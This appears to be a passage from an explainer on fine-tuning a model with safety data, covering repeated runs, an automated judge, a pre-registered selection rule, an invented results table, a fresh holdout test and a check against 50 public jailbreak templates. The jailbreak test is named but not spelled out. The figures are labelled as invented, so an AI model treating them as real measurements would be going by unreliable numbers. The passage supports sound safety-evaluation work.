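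Each model answers every harmful request five times at the temperature that customers will use. A request counts as a failure if any of the five answers is harmful. An automated judge flags answers that appear harmful, and a person then reads all the flagged answers and 100 of the others for each model.

The company should write down its rule for choosing before it sees any results. Here it picks the smallest amount of safety data for which every run meets three conditions: at most six failures among the 300 harmful requests, at most ten more refusals of harmless requests than the original model, and task quality within two points of the average without safety data. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

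| Refusals added | Harmful requests failed, of 300 | Harmless requests refused, of 500 | Support dialogues handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 14 | 71% |
| 0 | 38, 61, 45 | 9, 7, 10 | 86%, 85%, 87% |
| 75 | 5, 14, 6 | 13, 12, 15 | 86%, 86%, 85% |
| 225 | 3, 5, 2 | 18, 21, 17 | 85%, 86%, 85% |
| 750 | 2, 1, 3 | 44, 52, 39 | 85%, 84%, 85% |

With a single run, 75 refusals could have looked sufficient, but the model from the second run failed on 14 requests. The models trained with 750 refused too many harmless requests. The company therefore chooses 225 and deploys one of those three models.

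The company now runs the final test on that model. It needs fresh requests because it chose the model partly for its results on the first 300, and some of those results were luck. If it wants to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 2%, it can accept at most 12 failures in 1,000 requests. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass about four times in five, and one with a rate of 1.5% only about one time in four, so the model has to be clearly better than the target to be likely to pass.

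The company also tries 50 public jailbreak templates on 20 harmful requests and counts how many requests the new model complies with under at least one template. Many released models do badly on this test, so the company compares the count with the original model's and rejects the new model if its count is clearly higher.

If the model passes both tests, the company stops adding safety data and deploys it. If the model fails, the company can lower the learning rate, rewrite the refusals in the style of its dialogues, or try a brief repair after fine-tuning. Each new candidate needs a new set of final requests. If the company reuses the old set, it learns which requests to fix, and repeated attempts will eventually produce a pass by luck. The company should decide in advance how many candidates it will try. If the second candidate fails, it can use the original model with a good prompt, which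 handles 71% of the dialogues well in this example.
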